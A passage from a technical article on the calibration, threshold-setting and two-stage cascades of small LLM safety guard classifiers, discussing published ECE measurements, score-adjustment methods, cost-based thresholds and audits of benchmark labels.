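| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 70 | 96% | 80% | 16 points | 11.2 |

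The ECE is 11.7%, nearly all of it from overconfidence in the top bin.

ECE computed from the confidence of each verdict can be low even when the score is miscalibrated. Suppose a guard gives every verdict with a confidence of 0.9. Half its verdicts are "unsafe", and 80% of those are right. The other half are "safe", and all of those are right. Accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is zero, yet 80% of the messages scored 0.9 are violations and none of those scored 0.1 are. To check the score, the evaluator has to bin messages by score and count the violations in each bin. A calibrated score can also be useless. If 1% of messages are violations, a guard that scores every message 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two messages apart.

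### The guards of 2023 and 2024

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public datasets. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, at 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. On responses, the averages ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. Most of the calibration error seemed to come from overconfidence. On WildGuard's test prompts, for example, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most verdicts with over 90% confidence.

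ECE varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. WildGuard's policy is stricter than OpenAI Moderation's, so it can confidently and correctly flag a prompt under its own policy that the dataset labels harmless. This counts as miscalibration in the ECE. Some of the miscalibration Liu and colleagues measured is therefore probably a mismatch between policies, which adjusting confidence scores can't remove.

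Overconfidence explains the jailbreak results less well. On the adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures are right, at least 21 points of the ECE came from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An operator who sent WildGuard's low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would have sent them many jailbreaks that it had classified correctly.

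Liu and colleagues also split the adversarial responses by the chatbot that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on one chatbot's responses to 37.3% on another's. Two guards classified every response in one group correctly, so the groups may be too small for precise figures, but other guards' ECE varied in the same way.

A simpler experiment shows one source of the trouble. The team replaced chatbot responses with a single space and asked Llama Guard 3 whether the response was safe. A blank response can't be harmful, but the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after a harmless prompt and 16.4% after a harmful one. The guard was largely classifying the prompt, so its score for a response doesn't measure the response alone.

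### Newer guards on familiar and unfamiliar input

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant newer measurements because it includes several small guards. On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2.1% and 9.3%. Its average was about 6.5%, less than half the best prompt average from 2024.

Qwen3Guard's results on SafeRLHF, a test of chatbot responses, imply that its confidence was surprisingly low. It had an F1 of 65.5 and an ECE of 9.3%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on Astroware's newer guard for responses, puts the share of unsafe responses in that test at 55.2%. With that share, at least 28% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts must have been wrong, so its average confidence can't have been above about 81%. Qwen3Guard may really be less confident than older guards, but the result also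 depends on how an evaluator counts the probability of its "controversial" label.

Calibration was no longer good when Pham and colleagues changed the kind of input. ATBench contains logs of AI agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs such logs with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with custom policies. The figures are ECE in percent.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
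|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion | 33.6 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard, 4 billion | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| DynaGuard, 4 billion | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 |
| UniGuard, 0.6 billion | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Every guard except the team's own UniGuard had an ECE above 30% on at least one test. Much of this calibration error comes from inaccurate classification. The small Qwen3Guard, for example, had an F1 of only 9.8 on ATBench, which means that it passed nearly all the harmful logs. Its ECE shows that its confidence scores gave little indication of these mistakes. A guard's scores can be reliable for chat messages but not for agent logs, so a single calibration figure for a model is of little use.

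Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tested larger guards with smooth ECE, a variant that replaces the bins with a smoothed curve. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons before its verdict, had a higher F1 than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on all three datasets with results for both. But it was worse calibrated on all three, with errors of 14.1%, 17.7% and 7.6% compared with 11.9%, 16.9% and 5.1%. A likely reason is that the verdict is almost settled once the model has written out its reasoning, so the probability of the last word reflects that reasoning and not the model's initial uncertainty. This favors single-pass guards like Shieldstral when the score matters, but the evidence isn't strong because it covers only three datasets and the gaps are small.

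Error figures from separate papers aren't comparable. For Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, Liu and colleagues report an error of 32.3% and Jiang and colleagues report 11.9%. The two groups used different measures, and probably different prompts and labels.

### Adjusting scores after training

The cheapest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number *T*, the temperature:

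score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

With *T* at 2, a difference of 2 becomes 1, and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A score of 0.12 rises to 0.27. The ranking and all verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Verdicts at other thresholds can change. For example, a threshold of 0.8 would flag this text before the adjustment but not after. A team chooses *T* by minimizing cross-entropy loss on labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on.

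Temperature scaling treats both verdicts alike, so it can't correct a guard's bias towards one of them. Contextual calibration estimates this bias by giving the guard a blank input and recording the difference *d*₀ between the logits. It then uses *d* − *d*₀ for real inputs. This needs no labels, but it assumes that a blank input should score 0.5.

That assumption is odd for a safety classifier, because a blank message is harmless. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, but contextual calibration treats this as a bias and corrects for it. The correction raises a harm score of 0.01 to 0.67, which counts as a violation. It cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on two sets of harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation.

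Batch calibration also shifts *d*, but it estimates the lean from a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. It divides the probability of each verdict by that verdict's average probability over the batch, then rescales the two results to sum to 1. If the average score is 0.02, a text that scores 0.02 moves to 0.5. This is reasonable if about half the batch is harmful, but on ordinary traffic it would flag every text with an above-average score.

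Liu and colleagues tried all three. They chose each guard's temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, and used that temperature for every dataset.

| Method | What it needs | Average ECE on prompts | Average ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | Fell for 4 of 6 guards | Fell for 8 of 9 guards |
| Contextual calibration | A blank input | Fell for 5 of 6 guards | Fell for 2 of 9 guards |
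| Batch calibration | Unlabelled inputs from the target traffic | Rose for all 6 guards | Fell for 5 of 9 guards |

The improvements were mostly small. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses by between 0.5 and 3.3 points for eight of the nine guards, but raised it by 3.1 points for MD-Judge, the best of the nine. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts when no labelled data is available, but it did not always help in their own tests. For Llama Guard 3, it raised the ECE from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI Moderation and from 14.5% to 21.7% on ToxicChat, though it lowered the ECE on the other five prompt sets. ToxicChat contains real conversations, so it is probably closer to what most operators would see.

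Temperature scaling reduced calibration error more for Pham and colleagues, who had labelled examples in several formats, including agent logs. An uncalibrated version of UniGuard had an average ECE of about 30% on the three unfamiliar tests. Temperature scaling lowered the average to 18.5%, contextual calibration to 15.3%, and Thermometer, in which a second model predicts a suitable temperature, to about 10%. A team with labelled data could also fit a temperature and a shift together, which amounts to ordinary logistic regression on *d*.

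### Training a guard to give better scores

UniGuard learns calibration during training. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, as logs of a single agent, and as logs of several agents working together. They then retrained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on the originals and the rewrites with an extra penalty:

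penalty = 0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

Here *c* is the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version of a case, and *r* is the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. Suppose the guard is 95% confident in its verdict on a chat message but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% when the same case appears as an agent log. The excess is 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.30, and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Swapping *c* and *r* halves the penalty, because the team considers overconfidence more dangerous than excessive doubt.

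The target *r* comes from the guard's own probabilities, not from its accuracy. The penalty mainly discourages the guard from being much more confident about one format than another. A guard that was certain of every training case in every format would incur no penalty. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated scores, and the argument for using it depends on the results.

UniGuard was well calibrated on the three unfamiliar tests. Without the penalty, its ECE rose from 7.9% to 26.4% on ATBench, from 10.0% to 38.1% on PolicyGuardBench and from 5.9% to 25.4% on DynaBench. F1 changed by no more than about two points on any of them, so the penalty improved calibration with little effect on classification. On the eight familiar tests, UniGuard's average ECE was almost the same as Qwen3Guard's. The results on the unfamiliar tests are the clearest evidence so far that a very small guard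 can produce usable scores on unfamiliar kinds of input, although they come from one team and one base model.

Jiang and colleagues used no calibration penalty. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a safety policy and scores a response, and its main purpose is to provide feedback for training other models. The team trained it on the same response under a strict and a lenient version of a rule, with this loss:

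loss = −ln σ(*d*_strict − *d*_lenient − *m*)

Here σ is the logistic function, *d* is the log-odds of "unsafe" under each version, and *m* is the target gap between the two. The published formula swaps the strict and lenient terms, presumably a misprint. To make the pairs, a language model listed kinds of violation from worst to mildest and rewrote each rule to allow the milder ones. The team kept a pair only if it could be 95% confident that the strict version caught more than 95% of what the lenient one caught. In a manual check of 100 pairs, 85% had the intended order.

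The model also trained on policies with categories added or removed to suit each conversation. The figures below are smooth ECE in percent.

| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Llama 3.1 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 11.0 |
| Trained with neither addition | 5.6 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| Trained with the strictness pairs only | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Trained with both | 1.7 | 7.6 | 4.7 |

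Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but only the WildGuardMix results support this. On BeaverTails and CoSApien, the category changes made a larger difference. Ordinary training on labelled examples also improved calibration a lot on BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, which supplied much of the training data. CoSApien is the only one of these datasets that the model wasn't trained on, but it has just 200 prompts, so its figures are rough.

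Further training can also make a score less useful. HaloGuard 2.0, an 0.8-billion-parameter model that scores every token of a response, had a second round of training to correct its mistakes. Lenin and colleagues found that this round compressed the scores, so that no single threshold separated safe from unsafe as well as before. The scores for some kinds of response must have moved more than others, because a new threshold could have made up for compression alone. Averaging the parameters of the models from before and after the second round fixed most of the problem, as measured by F1. The team did not measure calibration error, so it is unknown whether the averaged scores resemble probabilities.

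### What release notes mean by "calibrated"

Jiang and colleagues call scores calibrated only if, among the responses given a particular score, the share that is acceptable equals that score. Developers of small guard models often use the term more loosely.

*Shieldstral* applies the term calibration to the levels of strictness that the model learns from each dataset's instructions. It also describes the version trained on public data as "well-calibrated to standard benchmarks", which seems to mean only that it does well on them. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 at a threshold of 0.5, but no calibration error. The documentation page describes a "continuous confidence score" and gives F1 at the same threshold. A good F1 at 0.5 shows that most scores fall on the correct side of the threshold, but not whether the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.95 is dependable.

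Astroware calls HaloGuard's probabilities calibrated, but the code on its page applies softmax to the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" with no adjustment afterwards, and the page gives no calibration error. Astroware also mentions calibrated scores for each category, but the documented response contains one category name and the probability of the overall verdict. Its advice that operators calibrate for their own deployment means choosing their own threshold.

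The default threshold gives some evidence of how well the scores match real frequencies. Astroware uses 0.65 for all categories and describes it as tuned. F1 is twice the number of violations caught, divided by the sum of items flagged and actual violations. Flagging one more item, with a probability *p* of being a violation, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. HaloGuard's F1 is 90.9, so with calibrated scores the best threshold would be about 0.45. If Astroware tuned the threshold for F1, items that HaloGuard scores at 0.65 are violations roughly 45% of the time, at least on the data used for tuning. This estimate is rough because the F1 is an average over seven benchmarks. The scores could also be calibrated if Astroware chose 0.65 to give extra weight to avoiding false alarms.

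HaloGuard's server splits any text over 1,200 tokens into overlapping windows and reports the score of the window with the highest risk. Even if the score for each window were perfectly calibrated, the score for the whole document wouldn't be. Suppose a document has ten windows, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a violation. The chance that at least one does is 65%, but the reported score would be 0.1. The real gap would be smaller because overlapping windows aren't independent.

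### When calibration matters

Many operators don't need calibrated scores. A team with one policy, steady traffic and a few hundred labelled examples can try several thresholds and keep the one that works best. The guard just needs to rank violations above harmless messages, since stretching or shifting every score would change only the threshold the team picks. For this use, a ranking measure such as AUPRC is more informative than ECE.

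Calibration matters when someone reads the score as the probability of a violation. If 1,000 messages each score 0.3, a trust and safety team might plan for about 300 violations, but that estimate is only as accurate as the calibration. Calculating a threshold from how harmful false positives and false negatives are also requires calibrated scores.

Calibration also matters for comparing policies. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends one question per policy, so an operator with ten policies gets ten scores for each message. Sending reviewers the highest-scoring messages makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means a similar risk for hate speech as for drug sales. A guard could rank messages perfectly within each policy and still fill the queue with harmless messages about drugs if its drug scores were too high.

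Calibration matters most for guards that accept any policy. A new rule has no labelled examples yet, so the operator can't tune a threshold and has to trust that 0.5 is about right. ECE on DynaBench ranged from 5.9% to 44.7%, which suggests that this is safe with only some guards.

An operator can check a guard's calibration by labelling a modest number of messages from one band of scores. A random sample is less useful because a thousand messages might include only ten violations. Suppose a team labels 200 messages with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and an average of 0.8, and finds that 130 of them, or 65%, break its policy. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the 15-point gap between 80% and 65% is very unlikely to be chance. The team would need a separate sample for each policy and each kind of input.

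## Setting thresholds and sending uncertain cases onward

Shieldstral's default threshold is 0.5 and HaloGuard's is 0.65. Neither can suit every operator, because the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common violations are in the operator's traffic.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose the score *p* is calibrated, so it equals the probability that an item breaks the policy. If the operator flags the item, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − *p*. If the operator lets it through, the chance of a miss is *p*. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

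*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so a team has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss, without having to put a price on a missed threat.

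The same formula shows when a default threshold is appropriate. With calibrated scores, 0.5 is right when both errors are equally bad, and 0.65 is right when a false alarm is almost twice as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.65 could make sense for a guard in front of a chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests, but it would be a poor choice for a guard that screens messages to children.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the operator does with flagged requests. Blocking a harmless request annoys the user, while logging it does almost no harm. An operator can therefore set several thresholds on one score, for example logging everything above 0.05 and blocking only above 0.9.

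### When violations are rare

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average false positive rate of 4.3% and false negative rate of 9.5% for its smaller model on seven benchmarks. If the model kept those rates on 100,000 real requests, of which 1% were harmful, it would catch 905 of the 1,000 harmful requests. It would also flag 4,257 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only 905 of its 5,162 flags, or 17.5%, would be correct.

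| Share of requests that are harmful | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,050 | 950 | 3,870 | 70.0% |
| 1% | 905 | 95 | 4,257 | 17.5% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 4,296 | 2.1% |

A person spending 30 seconds on each flag would need 43 hours to check the 5,162 flags in the middle row. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct at the same recall.

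The FPR on everyday traffic may well be that low, since benchmarks often include harmless prompts chosen to be confusing. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that plugs into the model it protects. In a set of ordinary traffic, it flagged only 0.215% of responses. At that rate, the 99,000 harmless requests would produce about 213 false alarms. But an operator can't assume this rate without measuring it on their own traffic.

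Rarity also changes what a score means, and the operator can correct for this by moving the threshold. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a test in which half the items are harmful, and the costs call for a threshold of 0.1. In production, only 1% of requests are harmful. The odds at the threshold then have to rise by the same factor by which the odds of harm have fallen:

new threshold odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 11

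Odds of 11 to 1 correspond to a score of 0.92. If the harmful share later rises to 5%, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.68, so the operator should flag requests at lower scores. The formula assumes that only the share changes. If people start using a new jailbreak, the harmful requests look different too, and the guard may give them low scores.

OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model works and performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier isn't open-weight, but it shows how the share of correct flags can change in practice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice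 as likely to contain abuse. For example, if 200 of the existing tool's 1,000 flags were correct, the new classifier would make 520 flags with about 200 correct, raising the share from 20% to about 38%.

Early users of the classifier reported very different results, so an operator shouldn't expect to match another company's share of correct flags. Reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags, while at another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures don't isolate the effect of rarity, because the first covers only high-confidence flags and the second counts bans rather than confirmed images.

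### Choosing a threshold on local traffic

If the scores aren't calibrated, the team can choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled messages from its own service. For each candidate threshold, it multiplies the number of false alarms by the harm assigned to each one, does the same for misses, and adds the two. It then picks the threshold with the lowest total. If violations are more common in the sample than in real traffic, the team has to reweight the counts to match the traffic.

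Many teams would find it easier to set a limit on false alarms. To hold the FPR to 1%, a team could score 2,000 harmless messages and place the threshold so that only 20 score above it. The true FPR could still be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%, so a team with a firm limit of 1% has to aim for a lower measured rate. Even if none of *n* harmless messages causes a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so a team needs about 300 harmless messages with no false alarms to support a claim of 1% or less.

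In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested a 322-million-parameter guard on 607 Chinese prompts, mostly about law and compliance. The guard flagged one of 238 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 0.42%. Chen gives a 95% interval of 0.07% to 2.34%, so the true rate could be more than five times the reported one. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Two versions of the guard with this same rate flagged 27.0% and 19.8% of the harmless questions on a broader Chinese safety benchmark.

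Misses are harder to measure because violations are rare. If 1% of messages are violations, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50, and an estimated recall of 90% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The team can find more violations by labelling extra high-scoring messages, but it also needs to label a sample of low-scoring ones to find the misses.

Whichever method the team uses, it should test the chosen threshold on messages that weren't used to choose it. When a team picks the best of 50 candidate thresholds, part of that threshold's advantage is due to chance. Chen used 15% of the data to choose the cascade's threshold and kept another 15% for testing.

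### One threshold or one per category

Using a single threshold is simple, but it means treating missed mild profanity as seriously as missed instructions for self-harm. With calibrated scores, an operator could set each threshold based only on how bad the errors would be, for example by flagging profanity above 0.8 and self-harm instructions above 0.05.

Accuracy also differs between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation service that returns a score and a yes/no flag for each of 13 categories. The service's AUPRC, measured in 2024, was 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. AUPRC tends to be lower for categories that are rare in the test, which may explain part of the gap, but a threshold that catches most sexual content with few false alarms could easily do much worse on threats.

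Each category with its own threshold needs its own labelled sample. Twelve known violations are too few, because one or two unusual messages would determine the threshold. It is sensible to start with a shared threshold and change it only for categories that have enough labels or where errors have clearly different consequences.

False alarms also add up across categories. If an operator asks Shieldstral ten questions about each message, and each question has an FPR of 1%, up to 10% of harmless messages will be flagged at least once. The operator therefore needs a limit on the overall FPR as well as on the FPR of each question.

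A shared threshold can also hide differences within a category. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that OpenAI's classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They argue that publishing such figures helps organizations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. A lower threshold for all images would catch more abuse in every group but also cause more false alarms. If the classifier is worse at telling abusive from harmless images in one group, lowering the threshold wouldn't fix that.

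Some guards have no numerical threshold. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reads a policy and writes a verdict, so the operator has to express strictness in words. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes a sample spam policy that permits content with only "very low confidence signals" of spam and lowers the severity by one level in unclear cases. Such wording is easy to read and edit, but the operator has to test each change to find out how many more messages it will flag.

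### A middle band for uncertain cases

An operator can set two thresholds on the guard's score, then pass items below the lower one, block items above the upper one, and send those in between to a larger model or a person.

The costs determine this band too. Suppose a review costs 0.2, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, and assume the reviewer is always right. Passing an item with score *p* costs 9*p* on average, which is more than a review once *p* exceeds 0.2 / 9, or about 0.022. Blocking it costs 1 − *p* on average, which is more than a review while *p* is below 0.8. The operator should therefore review everything that scores between 0.022 and 0.8. If a review costs more than 0.9, the band disappears, because passing and blocking both cost 0.9 at a score of 0.1, and at any other score one of them costs less.

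Chen uses a different rule, which escalates an item when the first model's confidence in its own verdict is too low. With a confidence threshold of 0.70, items that score between 0.3 and 0.7 are escalated. This suits an operator who considers the two errors about equally bad. If missing a harmful item is nine times as bad as flagging a safe one, the rule would still pass an item that scores 0.2 without a second look, although a single threshold of 0.1 would flag it.

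A band also can't catch mistakes that the first model makes with high confidence. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which tests a chain of lightweight classifiers followed by a compact model, identifies "confident miscalibration" as a failure specific to safety cascades. COGNIT-Guard is vulnerable to it because the lightweight classifier that decides what to escalate has an ECE of 13.1%, compared with 1.1% for its larger model. One alternative is SafeRoute, which trains a separate model to recognize hard prompts and send them to a larger guard.

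Sending only flagged items to the second stage is simpler, but the larger model can then remove false alarms but cannot catch harmful items that the first stage missed. *PGuard* describes this limit as intrinsic to any cascade. The operator can reduce these misses by lowering the first stage's threshold, which is roughly what OpenAI does when it runs small, high-recall classifiers before its reasoning model.

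Suppose a lower threshold gives the small guard an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 2%, and the larger model is wrong about 5% of the items it receives. For 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, the results would be as follows.

| | HaloGuard's average rates, one stage | Invented two-stage cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Items sent to the larger model | 0 | 10,880 |
| Harmful requests caught | 905 | 931 |
| Harmful requests missed | 95 | 69 |
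| False alarms | 4,257 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17.5% | 65.3% |

The cascade is better in every respect, but the 5% is optimistic. The larger model receives the items that were hard for the small one, so it will probably make more mistakes on them than on an ordinary test. Models trained on the same data will also make some of the same errors, so the 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard may perform worse as a second stage for the 0.8-billion one than it does on benchmarks.

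A person can review uncertain posts or images if they can wait. Someone using a chatbot won't wait for a moderator, so the operator has to refuse uncertain requests, answer them and review them later, or use a larger model to check them. To get access to OpenAI's child-safety classifier, an organization must have a way for people to review flagged images and to report them to the US clearing house for such material, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

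### The cost and delay of a cascade

If every item goes through the small model and a share *r* goes on to the larger one, then

average delay = small model's delay + *r* × larger model's delay

The same formula works for computing time. With the timings from Zaratiana and colleagues (26 milliseconds for their encoder and 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard) and the 10.9% escalation rate from the example above, the average delay would be 26 + 0.109 × 426, or about 72 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the larger model alone. But the escalated items would take 452 milliseconds, and because they are more than 5% of traffic, the 95th-percentile delay would also be around 452. An operator who promises a fast response to 95% of users has to escalate fewer than 5% of requests.

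A cascade saves time only if its first stage is much faster than its second, but COGNIT-Guard's first stage is slower. Chen ran 130 prompts through the live system. The first stage, running on an ordinary processor, settled 123 of them in an average of 38.91 milliseconds. The other seven averaged 89.48 milliseconds: 38.91 for the first stage, 28.80 to pass the prompt along, and 21.77 for the larger model on an AI accelerator. The overall average was 41.63 milliseconds, almost twice the larger model's time alone. If sending prompts directly to the larger model also added the 28.80 milliseconds, each would take 50.57, and the cascade would be slightly faster on average.

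The cascade looks better in Chen's offline test. At a confidence threshold of 0.80, it escalated 33.7% of 635 prompts and had a reported average time of 14.27 milliseconds, compared with 21.76 for the larger model alone. The first stage took 10.50 milliseconds because the software had already prepared its inputs. The reported average also appears to leave out the first stage's time for escalated prompts. Including it gives 10.50 + 0.337 × 21.77, or about 17.8 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to pass prompts between the models.

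The live cascade got 129 of 130 prompts right, with no false alarms on 48 harmless ones. That sample is too small to show that the cascade is more accurate than the larger model. The actual false-positive rate could be as high as 6%, and the offline test found a rate of 2.52% at the same threshold of 0.70.

The share of items to escalate varies widely between models, so an operator can't copy a confidence threshold from one model to another. *GLiNER Guard* pairs a 147-million-parameter encoder with an 8-billion-parameter guard. On PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark, a confidence threshold of 0.95 sent 43% of prompts and 35% of responses to the larger guard, with F1 scores of 77.4 and 65.0. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased F1 to 81.1 and 70.2 but escalated 62% of prompts and 58% of responses. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer difficult cases than the benchmark, so a smaller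 share might be escalated in practice.

A single large model is sometimes a better choice than a cascade. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares the two, using general language models and putting a price on each mistake. If delay is ignored, the large model usually did better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. One cascade beat the large model at almost any price per mistake, so the choice of first model matters a lot. The paper didn't test safety classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to them. A cascade saves a little money on every request, and a few extra misses can cancel that saving if each one is expensive.

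The guide by Ponak and colleagues also treats a single model as a serious option. It proposes choosing a model by its accuracy on the operator's own policy, its cost at the operator's scale, its speed, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. Ease of steering matters especially in a cascade. If the first stage has fixed categories and the operator bans something new, the first stage may pass that content with high confidence, so it never reaches the larger model. PolicyLM avoids part of this problem because it takes the operator's policy as input. The guide shows how to combine it with specialist models in live chat, including Roblox's classifier for personal information.

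### When to set the threshold again

A threshold can be right even when only a small share of its flags are correct. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should accept up to nine false alarms for one more catch. A better test than the share of correct flags is to label about 100 messages that score just above the threshold. With that nine-to-one ratio, about 10 of them should be violations. If 40 are, the threshold is too high, and if only one or two are, it is too low. This check works even when the scores aren't calibrated.

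Other signs of a bad threshold are easier to spot in everyday use:

- The share of flagged messages jumps although nothing obvious has changed in the traffic.
- Reviewers find many violations in a random sample of messages that the guard passed.
- One category or language produces most of the successful appeals.
- The middle band grows until reviewers can't keep up, and they start approving items without reading them properly.

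A reworded policy needs a new threshold, even if its meaning seems the same, because rewording a question can shift a guard's scores. Each new language also needs its own check, since the smaller HaloGuard flagged more than 60% of harmless prompts in some language groups. OpenAI's guide recommends having a route to manual review for ambiguous cases, particularly where regions or languages differ.

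A new model version can shift the scores even when its benchmark results barely change. Chen's two versions had the same FPR on compliance questions but differed by seven points on the broader benchmark. Before switching, an operator can run the new version alongside the old one without acting on its outputs, and set its threshold so that both versions flag the same share of messages. People then label the messages on which the two disagree. This takes far less work than labelling a new random sample and shows which version makes the worse mistakes.

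## Testing a classifier beyond its benchmark score

A benchmark score predicts how well a guard will work in deployment only if the test labels are right, the test items are new to the guard and real traffic resembles the test data. The score also depends on the threshold the evaluator chose. Published reports on small guards are detailed enough to check some of this, and the checks reveal problems that F1 scores don't show.

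### When the test labels are wrong

Astroware's engineers collected 1,420 cases in which their guard's verdict differed from the label in an English benchmark, and judged each one by their own policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 731 wrong labels, 648 errors by the guard and 41 cases that the policy didn't settle. Of the apparent misses, 77% were harmless prompts labeled "harmful", such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabeled. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

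Correcting the wrong labels lowered the 0.8-billion-parameter model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%, and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3.

The published examples are convincing, since few operators would want to block a request for a joke about men. But a "mislabel" here is a label that contradicts Astroware's policy, and the benchmarks were labelled under their own policies. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a way to apply new safety policies without retraining, includes a similar audit of WildGuard's labels and attributes many of the disagreements to differing definitions rather than annotators' mistakes. For example, a response may open with a refusal and then give the harmful help. WildGuard labels refusal and harm separately, and a single safe/unsafe verdict can't express both. *PolyGuard* (2025) deals with the problem more openly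 by labelling two of its test sets twice, once with Llama Guard 3's policy prompt and once with Aegis's.

A bigger weakness is that Astroware's engineers reviewed only the failures. When a guard flags a harmless prompt that is mislabelled as harmful, the flag counts as correct and nobody reviews it. Suppose a test has 1,000 items labelled harmful, of which 100 are really harmless, and 1,000 labelled harmless, of which 20 are really harmful. The guard flags 900 of the first group, including 30 of the mislabelled ones, and 40 of the second group, including one that is really harmful.

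| Labels used | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Corrected only where the guard failed | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Corrected everywhere | 5.3% | 6.4% |

In this example, reviewing only the failures makes both error rates look lower than they are, and the true FPR is higher than the original one. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound because the engineers hadn't reviewed every failure. But labels can also be wrong where the classifier agreed with them, so the corrected figures aren't necessarily a lower bound.

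The corrections are also hard to reproduce. In the later of the two rounds, the engineers reviewed 74% of the misses. If 77% of the reviewed misses were mislabelled, the FNR should have fallen to about 4.3%, not 3.1%. The report attributes the lower FPR mainly to relabelled prompts joining the harmless pool. To account for the drop, that pool would have to grow by about a third, which would require roughly five harmful items for every harmless one in the benchmarks. But most items in ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are harmless. Averaging over benchmarks of different sizes may account for some of the gap.

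The competing guards' scores still use the uncorrected labels, and those guards probably lost points on many of the same prompts, so the 95.3 shouldn't be compared with their scores. Mo and colleagues avoided this bias in GuardZoo by relabelling every item, regardless of how any guard had classified it.

### Why a familiar source is easier

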